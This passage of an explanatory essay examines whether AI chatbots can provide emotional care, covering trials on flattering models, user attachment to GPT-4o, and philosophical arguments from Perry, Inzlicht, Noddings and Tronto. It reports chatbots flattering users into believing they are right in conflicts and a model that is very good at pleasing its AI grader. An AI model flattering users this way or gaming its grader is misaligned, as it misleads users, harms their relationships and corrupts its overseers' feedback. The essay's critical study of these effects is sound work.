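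People who got the flattering model were less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

These results cover only what people said they intended to do, and nobody followed up to see whether they made peace with a friend or spouse. But the results still show another way that Silver and Sutton's outer loop, which relies on users' reports, could fail. Someone whose chatbot has persuaded her that her sister is entirely to blame will report that the advice was excellent, and the loop will get no feedback from the sister.

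When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Their attachment is evidence that they wanted GPT-4o, but given Kirk and colleagues' results, it is weak evidence that the model was doing them good.

Companies have had a commercial reason to make their models warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. They note that some families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users.

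By late 2026, developers knew about the flattery problem and some were testing for it, but the incentive behind it remained. Zvi Mowshowitz has complained that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pleasing its grader. That grader is itself an AI, so removing users' thumbs-up ratings from training would not be enough to remove the incentive. Several companies now let users choose between personalities, but users make that choice with the same preferences that favoured flattery.

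### Whether care needs a carer who feels

Some critics think an AI system could do people good and still fail to give them care. The psychologist Anat Perry argues that empathy matters partly because the other person gives something up to offer it. A friend who drives two hours to sit with a bereaved man shows that he matters enough to her to give up that time. A chatbot can talk to him all night while talking to a million other people, so its attention doesn't show how much he matters to it.

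Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues replied to arguments of this kind in an article called "In praise of empathic AI". They think it is more useful to ask whether the person receiving the reply feels comforted and understood than whether the empathy is real. People tire of other people's troubles and sympathise more easily with some than with others. AI does not get tired and is available to people with nobody to talk to. Inzlicht and his colleagues also recognise risks, for example that people may come to expect unconditional support that no friend could give.

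The experiments partly support both sides. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and in two of the studies this link was stronger for human writers, as Perry would expect. But participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have been answering as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that a long, careful reply takes a machine almost no effort. Inzlicht co-wrote both this study and the one with the crisis volunteers, so most of the rating evidence discussed here comes from one side of the dispute, although it includes results that favour the other side.

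Philosophers who work on the ethics of care disagree about whether a chatbot can care for someone. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings describes care as a relation between two people. The carer gives the other person her full attention and is moved to act for his sake, and the relation is complete only when he recognises her care. A chatbot might leave him feeling cared for, but on this account nobody is caring for him.

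Joan Tronto's *Moral Boundaries* (1993) treats care as work with four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work of meeting it, and seeing how the person responds. She warns against reducing care to a sentiment. On her account, a chatbot could do part of the work, as long as somebody took responsibility for it and checked whether it had helped. OpenAI took responsibility for GPT-4o when it withdrew the update, but it had been judging how people responded by whether they liked the replies, which is a poor way to find out how they were doing.

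If Inzlicht is right, AI could learn emotional care in the same way as drug design, and the optimistic argument depends on finding a good enough score. Developers could use depression questionnaires, as the Therabot researchers did, or ask people how they were a month later. But these scores are slow to collect. Kirk's trial needed 2,028 people and four weeks to compare five versions of a model, whereas reinforcement learning compares thousands of individual replies. Developers would still have to train on a quicker measure and check it with long trials, much as a drug company tests drugs in the laboratory and then in patients.

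Some of the comfort may also depend on users' mistaken beliefs, which is a difficulty for Inzlicht's position. In the experiment with random labels, people got less from a reply if they thought a machine had written it, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer models made users somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Inzlicht can reply that people in his own experiments still rated AI's replies more highly than human ones when they knew which were AI's, so honesty reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it.

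If Perry or Noddings is right, the argument fails for one part of emotional care. Designers could define the task as writing comforting replies, and a system could beat every human at it, but someone who needs a person to care about them would still lack that. Better training would not help, because it would only improve the replies. The argument could still hold for the other parts. A person with severe depression mainly needs to recover, and neither Perry's objection nor Noddings's account gives her a reason to refuse a chatbot that makes recovery more likely, especially if the alternative is a waiting list.
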